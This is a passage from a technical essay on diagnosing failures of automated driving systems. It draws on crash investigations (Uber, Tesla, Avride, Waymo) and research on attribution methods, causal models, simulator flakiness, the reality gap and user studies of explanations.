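Priyadershi and colleagues also did the scoring themselves. They report that changing any one score by one step leaves all three verdicts the same. Changing two scores, however, can overturn two of the verdicts. If another rater gave the structural causal model one point less and the best non-causal alternative one point more, the gap would fall to 25% for incident investigation and 17% for data management. Hazard identification would still pass, at 37.5%. The researchers plan to have outside raters repeat the scoring and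 have promised to downgrade any verdict those raters contest.

The claim that a ranked list can't show what led to what is hard to dispute. However, the rubric covers only the type of output, so a causal graph with misplaced arrows scores as well as a correct one. In the paper's experiment, the fitted graph missed four of seven types of image disturbance. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that a non-causal method can still help investigators choose which possible causes to test first.

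### What a US investigator asks for

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which asks Waymo about school buses, shows what investigators want in practice. It contains 12 requests, and Waymo faced fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it failed to answer promptly and fully. The main technical requests fall under four questions.

| Question | What Waymo had to supply |
|---|---|
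| How often do the cars fail? | Complaints, reports and citations, and the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus |
| Which part went wrong? | Software versions and changes, failure mechanisms and failure modes |
| Were the cars outside their ODD? | Whether each car was within its ODD, and the cause of any exit |
| What happened in each incident? | Video synchronised with the car's planned path, its predictions for other road users, its speed and its acceleration, plus a brief explanation of its decision |

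For violations without a reportable crash, the video had to cover at least 30 seconds before the violation and at least 30 seconds after it. If the video didn't make the car's behaviour fully interpretable, Waymo had to add views of perception, planning or whatever else had influenced the decision.

NHTSA asked for planned and predicted paths, which a pipeline can supply more easily than an end-to-end network. It didn't ask for any particular measure, such as an attribution or a causal graph. The public evidence in the four investigations that follow likewise consists of logs, video, event counts and one replay.

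### Uber in Tempe

In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the car's log largely showed which component went wrong first, because it recorded each change in the perception system's label for the pedestrian. Each change was timed by how long remained before impact.

Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a later version of its software. That version recognised the pedestrian 88 m away, 4.5 seconds before the impact, and would have started braking about half a second later. The replay is an intervention, but it changed the whole program at once, so it doesn't show which changes mattered.

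In its 2019 report, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) nevertheless gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its test drivers among the contributing factors. Either an attentive driver or better software might have prevented the death, so both failures can pass the but-for test. Choosing which one to call *the* cause is partly a judgement about what people should have done, and that judgement can't be read from a log. The log also doesn't show why the label kept changing. Engineers would have had to test the perception software to find that out.

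### Tesla in Katy

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 in Katy, Texas, drove straight past the end of a residential street and crashed into a house, killing a person inside. The driver told police he had the car's self-driving software on (Condon, 2026). The software, Full Self Driving (Supervised), is a driver-assistance system, so the driver remains fully responsible. The victim's family sued Tesla, claiming in part that the technology failed to detect the end of the road and stop (Transport Topics, 2026).

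According to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), recorded data showed that the driver had engaged the software but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator pedal to 100%. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph at impact, on a street with a 30 mph limit. Investigators needed only a reliable record of the pedal position and speed to establish who was controlling the speed, not a model of the neural network.

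The pedal data don't explain why the driver accelerated. They also don't show whether the software would have stopped or turned at the end of the road if he hadn't pressed the pedal, which is closer to what the family's lawsuit is about. A simulated rerun without the pedal input could test that. Even if the software failed the test, it might not have caused this crash, because the override alone might have been enough. The NTSB's account is preliminary and doesn't yet give a probable cause.

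### Avride's lane changes

In May 2026, NHTSA began investigating Avride, which tests self-driving cars with a human operator on board. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) reports 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, one with an alleged minor injury. Investigators used video of each crash to identify several kinds of failure: cars changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects that partly blocked their lane, as the shuttle did.

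In August, Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles after reviewing the incidents, near misses and records of when the automated driving disengaged. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) gives Avride's explanation that "scenario-dependent constraints" could lead the system to make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". This describes the failure but hardly explains it, because it doesn't identify the scenarios or indicate whether the system failed to detect the other vehicle, mispredicted its path or planned for too small a gap. If "high confidence" means that the system's uncertainty scores were low, an alarm based on those scores would not have helped, but the report gives no scores.

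Avride released the repair between January and March, months before it formally identified the problem. Its updates restrict sideways manoeuvres and block a lane change when the software detects a possible conflict. Such a restriction can work even if nobody knows why the original plan was wrong, but not if perception fails to detect the other vehicle.

Avride's report contains no failure rates from before and after the updates, so outsiders can't tell how well the updates worked. The recall also covers only sideways manoeuvres and doesn't explain why some cars hit stationary objects or failed to slow down.

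After a problem around construction zones, Waymo restricted its cars' freeway driving until it could identify and address the root causes, according to NHTSA's June recall report (2026). It began updating the software on 16 June and started to resume freeway driving nine days later.

### Waymo and the school buses

A rising failure rate first led Waymo's engineers to blame the autumn 2025 violations on the change to prediction. The timing supports their explanation, since the recall report filed with NHTSA dates the first known event to 22 September, shortly after the new software had reached most of the fleet.

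The report gives no rates, however, and doesn't mention rerunning the incidents with the old prediction method. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's Safety Board also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. Waymo believed its repair had made its cars better than humans in this respect, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That comparison may help decide whether the risk is acceptable, but it doesn't explain why the cars passed the buses.

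A repair changes a whole fleet, so what happens afterwards is evidence about whether the explanation behind it was correct. Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The NTSB later added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Most of the incidents behind NHTSA's November query also came after the repair.

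That doesn't prove that the repair failed, because the two periods differ in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, while almost a year passed between the end of the repair and the query. As a hypothetical example, suppose NHTSA had counted 40 incidents in those nine weeks and 60 in the roughly 40 school weeks that followed. Most incidents would have come after the repair, but the weekly number would have fallen from 4.4 to 1.5. If the fleet also encountered more buses per week in the second period, the number of incidents per bus encountered would have fallen even further.

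Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA's filing marks the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). NHTSA could do it if Waymo has supplied the number of encounters with stopped school buses that the agency requested. Waymo responded publicly that it had received no citations since March. Citations are a poor substitute for a failure rate, since the first known event in Waymo's recall report didn't lead to a citation.

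Even an accurate failure rate would combine different failure modes. The 12 January incident followed a remote assistant's wrong answer. If most of the later incidents were like it, Waymo could have correctly diagnosed and completely repaired the autumn failures while its cars kept passing buses for another reason. To find out, investigators would have to sort the incidents by what the log shows just before each car moved off. The software may have classified the car as blocking the bus, received a wrong answer from an assistant or failed to recognise the bus's signals. The NTSB has established what the assistant answered in the January incident, but not yet why.

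## How can an explanation of a failure be checked?

A convincing explanation can be wrong. Engineers can check it by repairing the fault it identifies and seeing whether the failures stop, but a year after Waymo's school-bus repair, outsiders still can't tell whether they have. A quicker check is to test the explanation's fidelity, which is how well it matches what produced the behaviour.

An explanation of a failure can be checked only if it could turn out to be false. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) reports other researchers' argument that attention heatmaps and similar pictures often serve as descriptive aids rather than testable claims. A testable claim about a fault predicts the effect of an intervention and specifies in advance what would count against it. "Glare confused the shuttle" is too vague to test, but "With the van's headlights and the floodlight off,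 the shuttle will stop in at least nine of ten reruns" would be false if the shuttle stopped in fewer than nine.

### Deleting inputs and randomising the network

The deletion test checks an attribution by removing inputs from highest-ranked to lowest and recording how quickly the output changes. Hiding the trailer's side first cuts the shuttle's braking from 3 m/s² to zero. Hiding the reflectors first cuts it to 1 m/s², and it reaches zero only when the side is also hidden. A ranking with the side at the top therefore does better on this test. Engineers should also delete inputs in random order for comparison, because removing enough of any image will change the output.

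The deletion test can reject a good attribution when either of two causes, such as two stopped cars, is enough to produce the failure, because deleting one leaves the other in place. A grey patch over an object is also unlike anything in the training images, so the network may respond to the patch rather than to the object's absence.

A bad attribution can also pass the test, because both need a baseline. If "removing" a cue means replacing it with its value in an image where the side is visible and the reflectors are dark, only the reflectors appear to matter. An attribution with the same baseline would give the same result, but that only shows that the two calculations are consistent. The test also can't check an explanation of the 13 m in which the shuttle should have braked and didn't, because deleting the trailer's side and reflectors from those images, in any order, leaves the braking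 at zero.

Weight randomisation checks whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. Engineers replace the trained parameters with random numbers and compute the map again. If the new map still outlines the trailer, the outline comes from the image rather than from anything the network learned. This is a minimal test, because a map can depend on the trained parameters and still highlight the wrong things. *Feature salience* (2026), which used images with watermarks and images of varying lightness, concludes that explanations are driven by how salient a feature is, not by how informative it is for the task. A floodlight might therefore score highly just because it is bright.

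### Repeating the explanation

Running the same method twice on the same network shows how much of the explanation is sampling noise, which engineers can reduce by taking more samples. Retraining the network from a different random starting point can change the explanation much more than sampling noise does.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when a model's inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose a model predicts failures from rainfall and wiper speed, which nearly always rise together. One training run may produce a model that relies more on rainfall, and another an equally accurate model that relies more on wiper speed. A faithful ranking has to put rainfall first for one model and wiper speed first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't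 contain ties. The proof checker Lean has verified the argument.

In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found unstable rankings in 68%, which is probably an underestimate because the survey had only a 32% chance of detecting instability at its threshold. Their remedy is to train many models and average the attributions, accepting ties between inputs that are interchangeable. If the average gap between two inputs' importance is Δ and its standard deviation across training runs is σ, the number of models needed is about

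M = 2.71 · σ² / Δ².

If the gap is half the standard deviation, a single model ranks the two inputs in the wrong order 31% of the time (assuming a bell curve). The formula gives 11 models, and their average would rank the inputs wrongly about 5% of the time.

Averaging helps engineers who want to know what their training data tend to produce. It is less useful to an investigator, because a single network was driving when the shuttle crashed. If that network happened to rely on wiper speed, an average over 11 others would hide that.

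### When methods disagree

Comparing several explanation methods on the same network is of limited use as a check because the methods often give different answers. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found frequent disagreement. In interviews, 84% of practitioners said they had encountered this problem in their daily work, and they had no principled way of resolving it.

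*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) responded to disagreement between explanation methods by training networks so that the methods agree about them. This makes the results easier to report, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that methods that satisfy the usual mathematical axioms tend to produce similar attributions. Agreement between two such methods may therefore reflect their shared axioms, and is weaker evidence than agreement between an attribution and a rerun.

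Two methods can disagree without either having failed. The gradient and the Shapley values for the trailer's side and reflectors differ because they answer different questions. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that a ranking published without its baseline and other choices is an "underdetermined quantity". When two methods disagree, engineers should first check whether both answer the question they had in mind.

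### What an attribution cannot reveal

Engineers often want to know what would happen if an input changed a little. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of attributions can't reliably answer this. The class covers every method that is both complete and linear:

- *Complete* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output at the baseline.
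- *Linear* means that if the output is just a sum of separate contributions, one per input, each input's attribution depends only on its own contribution.

SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the actual input.

An example with one input shows the problem. Suppose two networks set the shuttle's braking from the trailer's visibility, which is 0.5 in the actual image and 0 at the baseline. (The numbers are hypothetical.)

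| Visibility of trailer | Network A brakes at | Network B brakes at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 0.4 | 1.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| 0.5 (actual) | 2 m/s² | 2 m/s² |
| 0.6 | 2.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |

Because of completeness, the attribution must be 2 m/s² for both networks, but a slightly clearer view of the trailer makes network A brake harder and network B brake less. An engineer who has only the attribution therefore can't tell which network is in the shuttle.

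Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs always exist if the networks under consideration are flexible enough. For any behaviour near the actual input and any attribution value, some network has both, because its behaviour farther away can be adjusted to make the sum come out right. It follows that any test which uses only the attribution to decide between two local behaviours satisfies

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

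Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent, both for the least favourable network. Tossing a coin also gives a sum of 1. (Caraker and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. This is a mistake, since SHAP has both.)

There are exceptions, since most attribution methods are accurate for linear models and a plain gradient correctly describes a small enough change. The theorem is also about the worst case, and real networks might be easier to explain. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used the attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all, then checked the predictions with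 direct trials. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

The image results come from networks that were not used for driving. They may be too pessimistic for driving because they concern single pixels, while an investigator usually wants to know about a whole trailer or floodlight.

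Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and observing the output. If a fifth of the possible glare levels would alter the shuttle's braking, testing ten random levels would miss the effect 11% of the time, and testing 20 would miss it 1% of the time. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several inputs vary together. In the paper's example with ten pixels, detecting a small effect at least 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs of the network. This is feasible for a single image but not for a driving simulation that takes a minute per run, so engineers still need attributions or expert judgement to choose what to vary.

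### Planting a known disturbance

Engineers can also create failures whose cause they already know and see whether a method finds it. Priyadershi and colleagues did this alongside their 19-criterion rubric. They added seven kinds of disturbance, at several strengths, to 1,996 real driving clips: extra brightness, darkness, random pixel noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a partly blocked sensor. They then ran an NVIDIA vision-language-action model (VLA) on one clean and 39 disturbed versions of each clip, for a total of 79,840 runs. They don't name the model, but it is probably Alpamayo R1, which two of them tested on 1,996 clips in other studies.

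| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| SHAP | True disturbance in the top five for 52.9% of matched silent failures |
| Fitted causal model | Effect found for 3 of 7 disturbances |
| Plain comparison of clean and disturbed runs | Effect found for 7 of 7 disturbances |
| Diagnosis learned from downstream signals | 30.4% correct, against 30.8% for always guessing the commonest class |

A silent failure here is a run in which the planned path's endpoint moved by more than 1 m but the reason the model generated stayed the same. How good a result 52.9% is depends on how many features SHAP had to rank. With 15 features, for example, five random picks would include the true disturbance a third of the time.

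SHAP also explained the VLA only indirectly, through a second, simpler model that used a table of features to predict how far the path would move. On new clips, that model accounted for only about 12% of the variance in path changes, so even a perfect explanation of it would reveal little about the VLA. The shape of a path can also predict how far it moves without causing the movement. In the run near a stop signal where a change in brightness moved the path by 32 m, SHAP ranked brightness eighth, below seven features that described the scene or the shape of the path.

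The causal model was a graph learned from the data. The researchers repeated the analysis with ten splits of the clips into training and test sets. Brightness, darkness and pixel noise had a route to the path change in all ten graphs, while the other four disturbances never appeared. When the researchers loosened the statistical threshold for including an arrow from 0.01 to 0.05, fog also appeared in all ten. Motion blur, rain and the blocked sensor were still missing at 0.10.

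Those three disturbances did change the paths, but their effects were smaller and each disturbance was absent from at least 92% of the runs. This made the effects hard to detect with the algorithm's test of dependence, so the missing arrows don't show that the VLA tolerates rain.

The plain comparison measured how much the path changed between clean and disturbed runs, and it found all seven effects. Priyadershi and colleagues class it as correlational evidence. I would call it an intervention, because the researchers added each disturbance themselves and left everything else in the clip unchanged, and a well-designed intervention can reveal a cause without a causal graph.

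However, for the first three methods, the researchers had a record of which disturbance they had added. Investigators of a real road crash have neither that record nor a copy of the same moment without the disturbance. The fourth method is closest to their situation because it had to infer the cause from its effects, and it did no better than guessing the most common class. The substitution test of Wan and colleagues, which reruns an event with corrected outputs, found the right component in every case on their benchmark. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results suggest that being able to rerun an event helps a great deal in finding the cause.

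A method that works on planted faults may not work on real ones, because engineers can plant only the faults they think of, and they usually plant one at a time. A method that recognises seven image filters might still miss a gap in the training data, or a crash caused by glare and slow brakes together.

### How many reruns are enough?

Tests that change something and rerun the event rely on the failure recurring when nothing is changed. If the shuttle hits the trailer in only 70% of identical reruns, a single safe run without the van is weak evidence that the van mattered, because 30% of runs end safely anyway. If removing the van had no effect, five independent runs would all end safely only 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.24% of the time.

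The number of runs needed depends on how often the original failure recurs. If the shuttle hit the trailer in only 20% of identical reruns, five safe runs in a row would happen by chance 33% of the time, and the engineers would need 14 safe runs to bring that probability below 5%. They should therefore begin by rerunning the unchanged event to measure how often the failure recurs.

Partial effects are harder to establish. Removing the van might cut collisions from 14 in 20 runs to 7 in 20, but a difference at least that large would occur about 6% of the time even if the van had no effect. One crash can also have several valid explanations, so a change that prevents the crash doesn't rule out other explanations.

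Simulators are often less repeatable than engineers expect. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA, with the driving network's parameters fixed. In 31.3% of the scenarios, the number of violations varied between runs. In one of them, the self-driving car reached a four-way junction at the same time as a red car. It got stuck in some runs, passed safely in others, and sometimes hit the red car, in one case hitting a motorcyclist as well. An engineer who saw only one of these runs might try to explain a collision or a deadlock, or might see no failure to explain.

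Ten repeats can also miss unstable scenarios. If the outcome differs in one run out of 20 on average, ten runs will all have the same outcome 60% of the time. The simpler simulator MetaDrive gave consistent results in every scenario, but consistent results can still be inaccurate.

How much results vary depends heavily on the set-up. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found unstable results in 4% to 68% of tests by one definition and in up to 74% by another, according to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026).

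Valle and colleagues adapted delta debugging to this kind of randomness. Delta debugging removes parts of a failing test, keeps any shorter version that still fails, and stops when no more parts can be removed. With random outcomes, a shortened test that passes by chance could make the algorithm keep a part that doesn't matter, and one that fails by chance could make it discard a part that does. Valle and colleagues therefore ran the original test 30 times, grouped its failures by type, and required a shortened test to produce the same type of failure at a similar rate over another 30 runs. Their faster versions first try several cuts using single runs, then undo them if the full check fails.

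The experiments with shortened tests covered a lift-dispatching system, a small wheeled robot and a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model (VLA). Randomness came from the lift software's search algorithm, the wheeled robot's simulator and communications, and the random numbers from which the VLA builds its actions. For the lifts and the wheeled robot, the shortened tests usually reproduced the failure more reliably than the original tests. On two of the wheeled robot's three circuits, the median reproduction rate was 100%.

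A shortened test is a useful explanation because what remains is enough to cause the failure, and engineers have much less to read. But it may leave out something that affected the outcome of the original test. If a passing cyclist sometimes made the shuttle slow down in time, removing the cyclist would make the crash happen more consistently, but the shortened test would no longer show why the shuttle had sometimes stopped.

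The computing cost is considerable. With 50 runs per check instead of 30, shortening a single test could take more than 24 hours.

### When the simulator is wrong

Reruns average out randomness, but they can't correct for consistent differences between the simulator and the road. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish between simulators that are easier than reality, which hide failures and give false confidence, and simulators that are harder, which raise false alarms. After a false alarm, an investigator might carefully and correctly explain a simulated failure that no real vehicle would have.

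More realistic simulation doesn't solve this problem. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, only 61 measured how well simulation matched reality in more than one respect, such as both sensor data and driving behaviour. Even those 61 don't establish which differences between simulation and reality change a test from pass to fail.

Simulators can also give different results for the same scenario. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in both a fast, simplified simulator and a slow, detailed one. The two simulators matched on whether the car failed in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. In most of these matching scenarios, the car failed in neither simulator. It failed in both in only 1.7% of scenarios. Between 6.5% and 25.4% of the failures in one simulator also occurred in the other,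 depending on the driving system and which simulator's failures were being checked.

Overall, the two simulators agreed about as often as two unrelated simulators with the same failure rates would. Calculated from the published rates, this chance agreement is about 77% where the actual agreement was 78.5%, and about 67% where it was 62.3%. An engineer who explained a failure found in the simplified simulator would usually be explaining one that the detailed simulator did not reproduce.

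*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes relying on failures that occur in more than one simulator. That should remove many false alarms, but simulators can share a flaw, such as camera images that are too clean.

A comparison with a physical vehicle is more informative. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove a small car around indoor tracks and ran the same driving software on a digital copy of the car. One driving system was a pipeline that detected obstacles by lidar, and the other was an end-to-end network with a camera. They also tried mixed reality, in which a real car drives and the computer draws simulated objects into its live sensor data. On an easy course nothing failed, but the harder ones gave these results:

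| Course and system | Failures in simulation | Failures in mixed reality | Failures in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles at a bend, pipeline | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Obstacles at a bend, end-to-end | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unfamiliar room, end-to-end | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator overpredicted failures in some cases and underpredicted them in others, and for the end-to-end network it was wrong in every run on both courses. Mixed reality matched the real failure counts, which suggests that the main problem was the simulated sensor data rather than the simulated motion of the car. The tests used a slow model car and few runs, so the rates won't carry over to roads.

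The researchers then applied the substitution test to the physical car. They gave the pipeline's planner the true positions of the obstacles, and it completed all eight runs at the bend without a failure. This is moderately strong evidence that perception was the cause. If the substitution made no difference, all four failures in the 16 runs would fall in the same group of eight about 8% of the time. The same test in simulation could not have identified the cause, because the simulated pipeline never failed.

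The shuttle's engineers should check that their simulator reproduces the original crash before they use it to explain the crash. The simulated shuttle should start braking 3.5 m before the trailer and hit it at 32 km/h, matching the log. They could then test the glare explanation on a closed track, with a real shuttle, a floodlight and a soft dummy trailer.

### Do explanations help people find faults?

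An explanation can pass all these tests and still not help an engineer. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging explanations by the decisions people make with them. For debugging, this would mean measuring how well the repaired model performs on new data. If engineers repair the model no better with an explanation than with the model's predictions alone, the explanation has no value for debugging, even if it is faithful.

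*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people used attribution maps to understand image classifiers. The maps helped them detect biases and identify strategies that were new to them, but none of the methods tested helped them understand failure cases. The maps were about as faithful and simple in that task as in the others, so better fidelity alone would probably not have helped. They probably failed because, like the saliency maps of driving scenes, they show where to look but not what mattered there.

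People may be better at finding faults when they can ask their own questions. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants looked for faults in a program that had learned its behaviour by trial and error. Some watched summary videos of the program, while others used a tool to search for particular behaviour. Those with the search tool found the faults more successfully, and the groups differed even more in how they worked. People using the search tool explored more rigorously and were more willing to give up a wrong hypothesis, while those watching the videos were more passive and frustrated.

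Users' ratings of an explanation are a poor substitute for measuring whether it helps them find the fault. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) asked non-experts to judge a classifier's predictions using similar examples. Better-chosen examples cut the time per item from 15.7 to 12.9 seconds, but the ratings were about the same however the examples were chosen, at about 4.4 when the prediction was correct and 3.2 when it was wrong. A developer who tried to maximise these ratings might favour explanations that make correct predictions look sensible, although investigators mostly need help with the wrong ones.

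None of these experiments involved a driving system or accident investigators. There is less evidence from engineers, but the two Volvo engineers who reviewed the same AI-generated diagnoses of truck incidents often disagreed about them, so an expert's approval is not a reliable test either.

It is also unclear how easily a wrong explanation misleads people. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026), which studies written explanations of a system that manages electricity supply, assumes that an operator will believe a well-written but false account. The paper says this assumption is untested and suggests that asking about ten participants to pick out the corrupted records would be enough for a first answer. A similar study for driving could give engineers crashes with planted faults, provide a true explanation for some crashes, a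 false one for others and none for the rest, and count the faults they find in each group.
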